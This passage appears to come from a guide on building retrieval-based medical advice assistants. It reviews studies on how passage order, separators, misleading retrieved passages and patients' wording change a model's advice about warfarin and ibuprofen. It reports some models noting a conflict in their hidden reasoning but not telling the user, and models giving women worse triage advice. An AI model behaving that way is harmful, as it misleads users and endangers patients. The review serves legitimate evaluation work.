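| Blank line | 56.5 | 47.2 |
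| Single line break | 52.3 | 43.5 |
| Line of hash signs | 51.3 | 43.8 |
| Tab | 57.1 | 33.5 |
| Extended whitespace | 54.5 | 39.8 |

This experiment is closer to an advice prompt than the others because the separators stand between different kinds of text and the model answers in words. But it covers one task and two models, with about 50 runs in the set-up that Jeoung and colleagues describe, and a test of that size can easily miss a real difference of several points. Llama scored 13.7 points lower with tabs than with blank lines, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant. The same experiment did detect an effect on both models when the researchers moved the instruction or the question, so separators probably matter less than order, though they may still matter.

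### What this means for retrieved passages

None of these experiments compared answers with and without line breaks in the retrieved passages. Spacing had its largest effects on small or older models, in prompts full of worked examples, and in tests where the answer was a single letter or category. This suggests that spacing matters less for a current model that reads three short passages and writes a paragraph. Removing the line breaks from the warfarin prompt would probably rarely change such a model's advice. When it did, the cause would probably be a lost border of the kind shown above, where a list item merges with the text after it.

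Keeping the line breaks uses only a handful of tokens, so a builder has little reason to strip them from the copy that goes into the prompt. Naming the separator may also help. When Su and colleagues added a line telling the model which character separated the examples, average accuracy rose on every test and model they tried, by between 1.5 and 27.9 points. In the warfarin template, a similar line could be "Three passages follow, separated by blank lines", though nobody in these studies tried this with passages.

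Builders need to test the embedding copy on their own documents. A builder could collect questions that should retrieve a particular warning passage, embed the documents with and without line breaks, and count how often the passage reaches the top three results in each case. To test the prompt copy, the builder would use the same passages in every run, remove their line breaks in half of the runs, and count how many answers mention the warning. If the builder changed both copies at once, a missing warning could mean either that the search didn't find the passage or that the model overlooked it. The test questions should also contain stray spaces and blank lines, as real ones do.

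## Does it matter which passage comes first and where the question stands?

The three passages in the warfarin example can be arranged in six orders, and the person's message can come before them, after them, or in both places, which makes 18 possible prompts with the same content. A pharmacist would presumably give the same advice after reading any one of them, but a language model may not. A position effect is a change in the model's answer caused by where a passage appears in the prompt rather than by what it says.

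Ten passages can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers can't test them all. They usually move the one passage that contains the answer to different positions in the prompt, keep the rest the same, and measure the model's accuracy at each position.

### The middle of a long prompt

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the test that made the effect widely known in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They added 9, 19 or 29 passages that a search program rated most relevant but that didn't contain the answer, and put the question last.

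Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage was at the very start or very end and lower when it was in between, forming a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages.

Even in 2023, the curve varied between models. In a simpler task, the model had to find one random code in a list of up to 300 and return the code paired with it. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect wherever the code stood, while the accuracy of a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position. The smallest Llama 2 model did better only when the code was near the end of the prompt, and the larger ones showed the U-shaped curve.

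Prompt length also changes how a passage's position affects accuracy. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models mostly did best with text near the end and had trouble with the middle and earlier parts. In long prompts, the middle was often better than the start. A builder who put the most important passage first because of the 2023 study would have placed it badly for many of those models.

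### The explanation from attention

The usual explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each step the model gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what it computes next. The weights add up to 1, so if they were all equal, a 40-token warning would get 20% of the total in a 200-token prompt and 1% in a 4,000-token prompt.

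Trained models do much better than that because their attention weights depend on meaning, but those weights seem to depend on position too. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites research in which tokens at the start and end of a prompt got a large share of the attention whether or not they were relevant. The first few tokens can act as "attention sinks", which draw attention even when they carry little meaning.

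*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared a Transformer, which uses attention, with two state-space models, which instead carry a running summary forward as they read. All three were small, with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 800 questions, with one useful document among ten. The Transformer was 5.2 points more accurate when that document came first than when it was in the middle. The state-space models had no such advantage (−0.1 and −1.8 points).

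That fits the explanation for the start of the prompt. But all three models also did 7.5 to 10.5 points better with the document last than in the middle, and attention can't explain this for the two models that have none. Behera and colleagues also compared two closely matched larger models, only one of which had some attention layers. The first-place advantage differed by 1.9 points between them, which could be chance. Among Transformers, those with a stronger pull of attention towards the first tokens had a larger first-place advantage, but the models also differed in size. The study establishes only that attention is a plausible cause of part of the effect.

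### How much remains in newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 design with 20 documents and models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They put the useful document in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place, with 500 questions in each language. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions.

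| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still show a U-shaped accuracy curve across passage positions, but it is much flatter than that of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could lose more than 20 points. Some of the remaining difference may be noise, since a gap of 2.1 points on 500 questions is about ten answers.

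However, this test was easier than a real search. Li and colleagues filled the other 19 places with random documents from the same collection, whereas the 2023 study used passages that looked relevant. An assistant asked about ibuprofen would get 19 other pages about painkillers, so the gaps in the table are probably smaller than they would be in a real search.

Reasoning before answering further reduced the effect of position. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more evenly across the five positions in thinking mode, which makes it write a long chain of reasoning first. In a companion test on multiple-choice questions, the researchers moved the correct option from A to D. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut DeepSeek-V4's gap from 8.1 points to 1.5 and Qwen3-235B's from 12.1 to 2.7, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6.

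### Does the order matter in a working system?

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) accept that position effects exist but argue that tests like these exaggerate them. They say the tests move one good passage among harmless ones, whereas a search program usually returns a mixture of helpful passages and passages that look helpful but aren't.

To measure how harmful such a passage is, they gave a model the question and the passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of a passage p on a question q is

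$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

so a passage that never tempts the model into answering scores 0. They called a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8. With the better search programs, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. A program that finds closer matches also finds more convincing wrong ones.

Position mattered for both the right passage and hard distractors. On Qwen 2.5 7B with five passages, moving the right passage from its worst position to its best raised accuracy from 79.0% to 82.7%. A hard distractor was more harmful at the start or end of the passages, where it led the model to give an answer 36% to 44% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% in the middle. Adding one hard distractor to the prompt lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, more than reordering the passages could recover.

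They then took the top five passages from a real search and arranged them in several ways. Two of the arrangements used what the controlled tests had revealed about each model. One put the best matches where the model made most use of a good passage, and the other put them where a bad passage did least harm. These are the accuracies in percent, with the question after the passages throughout:

| Model | Best match first | Best match last | Random | Placed for most use | Placed for least harm |
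|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

None of the arrangements differed significantly from random order. The search program ranks both helpful passages and hard distractors near the top, so either can end up in the favoured positions. The obvious choice, "best match first", came last or joint last on all four models, but the differences were small and didn't follow the same pattern with the other search programs.

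This seems right for a builder deciding how to order passages of unknown quality. It is less informative about the person who gets one answer from one order, because average accuracy can stay the same while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured those individual changes. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 retrieved passages in original, reversed and random order. For each question and number of passages, they computed $1 - 2\sigma$, where σ is the standard deviation of the three results, so the score is 100% when all three orders give the same result. All 11 models averaged above 80%, and GPT-4o and o3-mini averaged above 90%.

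Cao and colleagues conclude that builders needn't worry much about order, but suppose the marker counts each answer simply as right or wrong. If one order out of three gives a different result, σ is 0.47 and the question scores about 6%. An average of 90% then means that order decided whether the answer was right for roughly one question in ten, and an average of 80% means one in five. That may be tolerable for trivia, but Cao and colleagues warn that the remaining 10% could be a problem in high-stakes domains, which include drug safety.

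Passage order seems to matter less in short prompts. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimated how much each of ten passages contributed to an answer by leaving passages out and measuring how the probabilities of the answer's words changed. The passages averaged 50 to 90 words, and the models were small (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B). With the passages in the search program's order, the first ones had the most influence. When the researchers shuffled them, influence was spread evenly across positions, so the models had been responding to what the passages contained. Randl and colleagues suspect that the prompts were short enough for the models to take in whole. The warfarin prompt is shorter still, with three passages and 140 words.

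### Two passages that contradict each other

Order has a much larger effect when one passage denies what another asserts. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MisleadQA* with 959 multiple-choice questions on matters such as a US state's minimum wage on a given date. Each question came with a true passage and a false one, identical except for the answer. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both without any passages and with the true passage alone.

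The models chose the false answer in 3.9% of cases when the true passage came first and in 38.1% when the false passage came first. All six models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, did worse with the false passage first.

The size of this effect probably depends partly on the set-up. The researchers required single-letter answers, switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, and tested no large commercial models. Li and colleagues found 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without, and in about 25 of them the model without thinking had failed to resolve conflicts between documents. A model that compares the passages in writing before it answers should therefore depend less on which one it read first.

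Wang and colleagues also paired the right passage with one that was accurate but described a different year, place or entity. Order hardly mattered, and the models chose the wrong answer in 0.5% of cases when the right passage came first and 1.4% when it came second. The dosing leaflet in the warfarin prompt is like the second kind of passage, since it is accurate for other people. But the right passage in *MisleadQA* stated the answer outright, whereas the warfarin warning only lists conditions, so the model has to match one of them to the user's situation.

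In *MisleadQA*, the question and options came before the passages, so the first passage was also the closest to the question. Wang and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether its advantage came from being first or from being closest to the question.

### Question first or question last

In most tests, language models do worse when the question comes before the passages than when it comes after them. This is unexpected, because a model reads from left to right and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore use the question while processing the passages only if the question comes first.

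*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions about a text, using four datasets. Accuracy was over 14 points higher when the text came before the question and options than when it came after them. Some of this gap may come from moving the options along with the question, since a model that has to pick a letter needs the list of letters close to where it answers. An advice assistant doesn't have that problem because it isn't choosing from a list.

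Models that read images show the same pattern. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a version of Qwen3 that reads images scored 8.1 points lower on one test when the question came before the image than when it came after. The difference appeared in four of the five models. One older model answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first.

The question can also stand on both sides, at the price of a slightly longer prompt:

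```
Person's message:
{situation}

Passages:
{passages}

Person's message, repeated:
{situation}

Advice:
```

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested putting the question both before and after the text. Accuracy became nearly perfect when the task was to look up random codes, and the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had scored as low as 45.6% now got every answer right. With real passages, accuracy rose slightly when the answer passage came first and dropped slightly when it came anywhere else.

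Moving the question can also change the best place for a passage. Behera and colleagues found that a state-space model with no advantage for the first passage gained one of 10.3 points when the question stood both before and after the documents. When the question came only before them, the model's advantage for the last passage shrank from 7 points to 1. A different template, which also changed the wording and layout, cut the Transformer's advantage for the first passage from 7 points to half a point. These tests used small models and 200 questions, but they suggest that a builder has to choose the passage order and the question's place together, because an order that works well in one layout may work poorly in another.

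Some builders use the question-first layout without choosing it, because they put passages in a tool result or at the end of the user's message, after the person's question. When an assistant decides for itself when to search, the question always comes before the results. Repeating the person's message after the passages is a simple precaution in these cases, though there is little evidence that it helps with ordinary documents.

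### The 18 warfarin prompts

Nobody has run the 18 prompts, but these results suggest that most of them would get the same advice from a large current model that reasons before it answers. Each prompt is short, and the model's training data probably covered the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen.

The risky versions put the question first and the clinic's promotional page (C) right after it, which makes C both the first passage the model reads and the one nearest the question. The risk is higher with a small model that answers at once. C calls ibuprofen "a safe first step", while the warning list (B) advises people on blood thinners to ask first, so for this person the two passages nearly contradict each other. A program that sorts passages by similarity could easily put C first.

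Reversing the list wouldn't be a reliable fix. With the question last, a reversed list puts C right beside it. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that position worked best for good passages but also made hard distractors more harmful. The builder wants B in the best position, whichever that is, but the similarity score doesn't show which passage is the warning.

In a longer conversation, facts about the user can also end up where a model may miss them. Suppose someone mentions early on that they take warfarin and talks about their knee for a while before asking about ibuprofen, and the program then pastes in 20 passages. "I take warfarin" is now far from the end of a long prompt, where the models in the *HELMET* tests often missed things. The studies above moved only documents or questions, not facts about the user, so we can only guess how often a model would overlook one. Copying the person's medicines into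 the last lines of the prompt would avoid the problem.

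## What happens when a retrieved passage is wrong or does not fit the person?

A passage can lead a model to give bad advice even if it contains no instructions, because the model treats the passage as information. This can happen in four ways, shown here with invented passages for the person who takes warfarin and asks about ibuprofen.

| Problem with the passage | Example | What would reveal the problem |
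|---|---|---|
| False | "Ibuprofen does not affect people on blood thinners." | Knowing about the interaction |
| Outdated | A leaflet with a dose limit that regulators have since lowered | The leaflet's date, or a newer leaflet |
| Related but beside the point | A page about foods that people on warfarin should watch | Seeing that it never mentions painkillers |
| True for most people but not for this one | The dosing leaflet (A): "Most adults can take ibuprofen for joint pain." | The person's list of medicines |

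The clinic's promotional page (C) is harder to classify. Its claim that "Ibuprofen is a safe first step for sore knees" is true for many readers but false for someone on warfarin, because the page doesn't mention who should be careful.

### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

If a model learned about the interaction from many texts in training, a false passage puts the opposite claim in the prompt, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The training and the passage then both affect the same next-token probabilities.

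Early studies disagreed about whether models follow their training or the passage when the two conflict. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) describes work from 2021 in which models mostly stuck to their training after researchers replaced facts in a text with similar but wrong ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a later study in which models changed their answer about 96% of the time after reading one well-written passage. The studies also used different models, but a model is probably more likely to follow a well-argued passage than one with a swapped name.

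*ClashEval* tested how six models respond to wrong retrieved text, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a text that contained the answer. Wu and colleagues altered that answer by small or large amounts and asked the models the question with and without the text. When GPT-4o had been right on its own and the text was wrong, it followed the text in 60.8% of cases and kept its own answer in 32.7%. Claude Opus was the most resistant and followed the text in 31.3%. A model could resist every false text by ignoring all texts, so it also matters whether models accept correct ones. When only the text was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time, so Opus resisted more false texts than GPT-4o while accepting correct ones about as often.

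The models followed a retrieved text less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the answer's tokens without any text. When that probability was 10 points higher, the model followed the text 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject. This effect is weak, since even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to full confidence would make the model follow the text only 45 points less often.

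The size of the error mattered too. One text gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the text and 30 mg with it. When the researchers changed the figure to 3, 12 or 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, but when they changed it to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. A patient would also be unlikely to notice that a dose was 50% too high.

Models sometimes repeat absurd advice. In May 2024, news outlets reported that Google's AI search summaries had recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Wu and colleagues presume that the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. This seems to conflict with the finding that models resist wild errors. One possible reason is that the *ClashEval* questions have definite answers that a model may have learned. Few people write that glue doesn't belong on pizza, so the model may have learned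 little that contradicted the page.

Adding passages can make a model less likely to adopt a false answer from one of them. When Wu and colleagues added four other documents on similar subjects, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. When the first text was correct, the extra documents lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%, but GPT-4o's by only about two points.

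### Newer models, and what they tell the user

The models in *ClashEval* are now old, but newer ones still follow false documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 exam questions in health, psychology and economics. Every model answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, another model wrote a document supporting a wrong option.

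In a multiple-choice test, the models mostly chose the document's answer over their own. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other three. Only about a third of responses pointed out that the document conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and those responses were much more likely to end with the right answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models (which anyone can download) often noted the conflict in their reasoning but not in the justification they gave the user. Chat products usually hide that reasoning, so the user would not see that the model had noted a conflict.

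Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the false document. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models rated the plausibility, so experts might have ranked the documents differently. The test had no developer instructions, and the document came from a user rather than a search. A template that instructed the model to point out disagreements might raise the share of responses that flag them.

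A current model would probably comment on a retrieved page claiming that ibuprofen thickens the blood, but it might well not comment on one claiming that a short course of ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. The warfarin claim is more dangerous.

### Does a doctor's wording make a false claim more convincing?

Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues examined this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. They ran more than 3.4 million prompts through 20 models, according to Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, an article for the German news site heise. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models.)

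*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary for health managers, describes three sets of texts. The first contained real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that physicians had inserted. The second contained 140 health myths from social media, and the third contained invented clinical scenarios that physicians had checked. Dennstädt reports that, with a neutral prompt, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes in the press release that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

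The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two sets contained different claims. The myths included putting garlic in the rectum. The discharge notes advised cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet, or no citrus fruit before laboratory tests. This advice sounds much more reasonable, and *ClashEval* suggests that plausibility alone would raise adoption. The invented scenarios also weaken Klang's reading, because they were clinical too and the models rarely accepted their false claims.

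The researchers also ran a better test of authority, in which they kept the claim the same and changed who endorsed it. Science-Based Medicine reports 32% acceptance with neutral wording and 35% when the prompt stated that a senior clinician endorsed the claim. Stating that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance to about one in eight. The two prompts that Science-Based Medicine quotes also had different closing questions, so the endorsement wasn't the only difference between them. The results still suggest that simply saying a doctor endorses a claim raises acceptance by only a few percentage points.

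The overall rate is also worrying because these models accepted nearly a third of the false claims even though the neutral prompt asked them to find medically incorrect information. Advice assistants usually aren't asked to look for errors. However, Luo and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether the models had learned the correct facts in the first place, and many of the models were small. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) accepted over 45% of the claims on average. Those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%, and GPT-4o accepted 10.6%.

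Other evidence on apparent sources is mixed. Luo and colleagues wrote each false claim up as a social media post, an encyclopedia article and a scientific article. Most models complied about equally often with all three formats, but Claude Sonnet 5 was more reluctant with the more formal ones, which is the opposite of what the discharge notes seem to show. Luo and colleagues suspect that the formal versions contained more detail to object to. They also cite a 2026 test by Hongjian Zhou and colleagues in which the success rate of false medical claims depended on whether the prompt attributed them to an official guideline or to someone's own word. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presents itself as the first study of how a source's credibility affects a model's choice between two conflicting passages.

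In the warfarin prompt, a model could take the promotional page's phrase "our clinic" as a sign of advertising or as a sign of medical authority. (The label in front of a passage is a further cue, and Zhu and colleagues found that it could change adoption a great deal.)

### Related but beside the point

A passage can also mislead the model when it makes no false claim. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) found that the irrelevant passages a search ranked highest were also the most distracting, as measured by the distracting-effect score described earlier. Adding a re-ranker, a second program that sorts the results again, made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. This makes sense because an irrelevant passage ranks high by resembling an answer, and the same resemblance can mislead the model.

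They then put the right passage in the prompt together with one irrelevant passage. "Weak" distractors scored below 0.2 on their measure and "hard" ones above 0.8. The questions were ones that people had typed into Google. The table gives each model's accuracy with the right passage alone, in percent, and how many points it lost with each kind of distractor:

| Model | Right passage only | Loss with a weak distractor | Loss with a hard distractor |
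|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The largest model's score fell by about six points even though the text it was given contained the answer. Different models also tended to make errors on the same passages, so switching to another model would only partly help.

Accuracy fell far more when the search results contained no useful passage. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 86.4% right when at least one of five passages contained the answer and 39.8% when none did. Amiraz and colleagues filled many of those prompts with the most distracting passages they could find, so ordinary searches should do less harm. Further training on such prompts raised the lower figure to 68.9%.

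To find out what makes a passage distracting, the researchers also had a model write four types of passage. Of these, passages on a related topic were the least distracting. The most distracting gave a wrong answer with a hedge, such as "may have been", but passages that mentioned a wrong answer only to deny it were distracting too. In one example, the question was which film features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". Given one passage that correctly named *Honeysuckle Rose* and another that called *Smokey and the Bandit II* a popular misconception, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

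Health websites often publish pages that correct myths, which requires stating the myths. The sentence "Many people wrongly believe that ibuprofen is fine with blood thinners" contains nearly all of the wrong answer. A large current model would probably read it correctly, but a small one might not, and a splitter could remove the word "wrongly" by cutting the passage in the wrong place.

### Outdated passages, and passages written for someone else

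An outdated passage has most of the features that make models rely on a text. It was once true, it comes from a genuine source, and it often differs from the current version by a small change in one figure. The model's training data may also contain both versions. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this an intra-memory conflict and notes that it can leave a model uncertain and unstable.

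The model's knowledge can also be old when the passage is current, and then the model should follow the passage. The model can't easily tell this case from one where the passage is wrong, since in both the passage disagrees with what it learned. A date on the passage could distinguish them, but many programs paste only the text. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, warn that a system without the updated guideline will present the old advice as confidently as settled knowledge.

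A passage that is true for most people doesn't conflict with the model's existing knowledge. For example, an ibuprofen dosing leaflet is consistent with the model's knowledge that most adults can take the drug, so high confidence in that knowledge gives no protection when the user is someone who shouldn't. The leaflet is also plausible and comes from a reputable kind of source. The only error is in applying it to this user, so a program that checked each of its sentences against medical references would pass them all.

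Hardly any of the research covers passages that do not fit the person. Wu and colleagues state that their questions are strictly factual and need no multi-step reasoning. *MisleadQA* included accurate passages about the wrong year or place, but not passages written for a different kind of reader. DeVerna and colleagues come closest, arguing without an experiment that AI summaries can reduce qualified, context-dependent guidance to simple claims that are easier to read and more likely to mislead.

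Harm of this kind is also hard to document. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors couldn't recover the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had written. There is no evidence that it searched the web, so a bad page may not have been involved. Google's glue advice was publicly visible, but usually only the user and the company can see a private chat.

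### How many misleading passages can retrieval bear?

Retrieval still helps on many questions, so a builder needs to know when the harm from misleading passages outweighs the benefit of good ones. In an invented example, a model answers 80% of questions correctly by itself and 95% with a good passage. It follows a misleading passage 70% of the time and otherwise relies on its own knowledge, with its usual 80% accuracy. With a misleading passage it is then right in only 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of cases.

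Call the accuracy without retrieval b, the accuracy with a good passage g, the adoption rate a, and the share of questions that draw a misleading passage m. The accuracy with retrieval is

$$(1-m)\,g + m\,(1-a)\,b$$

and it equals b, the accuracy without retrieval, when

$$m^* = \frac{g-b}{g-(1-a)\,b} = \frac{0.95-0.80}{0.95-0.24} \approx 0.21$$

So retrieval helps as long as fewer than about 21% of questions draw a misleading passage. For 100 questions, the expected number of right answers is:

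| Questions with a misleading passage | Right with retrieval | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 80 |
| 10 | 87.9 | 80 |
| 20 | 80.8 | 80 |
| 30 | 73.7 | 80 |

A good passage raises the chance of a right answer by 15 percentage points and a misleading one lowers it by 56, so it takes nearly four good passages to make up for one misleading one. This assumes that the model is equally likely to adopt a misleading passage whether or not it would have answered correctly without it. *ClashEval* suggests that models adopt misleading passages more often when they are unsure, and they would often have gotten those questions wrong anyway. The share of misleading passages at which retrieval stops helping may therefore be somewhat higher than these figures imply.

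With *ClashEval*'s own figures for GPT-4o, the formula gives a limit of about 60%. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a text and 94.1% with a correct text, so correct texts helped it a lot. Many of the questions concerned obscure facts or recent news that no model could have learned.

A model that already knows a lot has less to gain from retrieval. If it is right 95% of the time alone and 97% with a good passage, and adopts only 20% of misleading passages, the limit drops to under 10%, even though this model is far harder to mislead. Cao and colleagues found signs of this with ordinary Wikipedia searches. For all 11 of their models, retrieval left the answer at least as good in more than 80% of cases. But some larger models did worse on this measure than smaller ones because they already knew more of the answers.

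The average can also improve while one group gets worse advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask about ibuprofen, 20 of them take warfarin, and the search returns only the dosing leaflet. The leaflet suits 980 of them and misleads the other 20, or 2%, which is far below the limit. With the invented numbers above, retrieval raises the total number of right answers from 800 to about 936, but lowers it from 16 to about 5 among the 20 people on warfarin.

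## How does the way people describe their situation change the advice?

So far, the person in the warfarin example has written two tidy sentences that include the one fact that matters. Real messages contain typos, worries, stories about relatives and mistaken beliefs, and some leave out the important fact. The developer writes the template and chooses the sources but doesn't control what the person writes.

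The user's message affects the advice in two ways. The program uses it to search for passages, and the model then reads it when writing the advice. Most of the experiments below put no retrieved passages in the prompt, so they tested only the second effect.

### Typos, extra spaces and dramatic language

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered about 200 patient messages without changing the medical facts. Some messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions, and others were cancer patients' questions with a short medical summary attached. The researchers made nine altered versions of each message and left out conditions where the patient's sex matters medically, such as prostate cancer. Each alteration represented a kind of patient. For example, typos and extra spaces imitated the writing of people with limited English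 or little computer experience, and hesitant wording imitated that of people with health anxiety.

GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, each answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have something like a lab test.

A model can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also measured how much the advice varied on the unaltered messages and subtracted that variation. The table shows the remainder, in percentage points, for the question of managing at home. The last column covers only cases where clinicians had supplied a reference answer.

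| Change to the message | Advice changed | Moved towards managing at home | Moved there wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorful" (dramatic or informal) language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra whitespace | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
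| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to manage at home. That figure is closer to how often the advice changed in either direction. Suggestions to manage at home rose by about four percentage points on average, and the rise for typos was too small to distinguish from chance.

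The models' overall accuracy hardly changed on these messages, so a developer who tracked only that figure would have missed the problem. Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit does much more harm than recommending an unnecessary one.

Women got worse advice than men. With extra whitespace in the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Most of the alterations changed the models' advice on whether to see a clinician more often for women, and more often led the models to wrongly tell women not to go. The gaps looked similar when the researchers deleted every mention of gender, asked each model to guess it, and grouped the patients by the guess. The models may be reacting to something in how a message is written.

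In a separate test, Gourabathina and colleagues asked the models to diagnose about 1,300 cases, most of them from medical licensing exams. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average when the models received an altered case through a simulated conversation with a patient, and by 7.5 points when they read the altered case description. These drops are almost equal, although the researchers conclude that conversation amplifies the problem. All seven alterations in this test, from adding exclamation marks to swapping the patient's gender, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. One possible reason is that the models had seen the original exam questions in training, so any change made the questions less familiar.

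The researchers used language models to write some of the alterations and to read the answers. They say they wanted to show that advice changes, and they don't claim that a given alteration reliably pushes it one way. GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now several generations old.

### Are human clinicians steadier?

In a follow-up, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) put the same three questions to four models and 36 medical students. The models were again GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a version of Palmyra-Med. The 800 texts included messages with altered gender or style, and cases that GPT-4 had rewritten as a doctor-patient conversation or a summary of one.

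The researchers found that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. They measured this with mutual information, which captures how well the advice on the original text predicts the advice on the altered one:

$$\mathrm{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a,b) is the share of cases that get advice a on the original version and advice b on the altered one. P(a) is the share that get advice a on the original, and P(b) is the share that get advice b on the altered version. A high score is supposed to mean that the advice is stable.

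This measure can give a low score to advice that never changes. If a model always answers "no" to managing at home, all three shares are 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the model scores 0. A student who answers "yes" in half the cases and never changes their mind scores log 2, or about 0.69. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low whether or not the wording changed their advice. The finding that models are more easily swayed than people is therefore weaker than it sounds, although this doesn't affect the changes counted in the earlier study.

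The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading a summary than after reading the original case, while the models' recommendations barely changed. Either the summaries left out or played down some symptoms, or models are better than people at reading text that a model wrote. This matters if an assistant passes its own summary of a patient's message to a nurse.

### The same illness in a different voice

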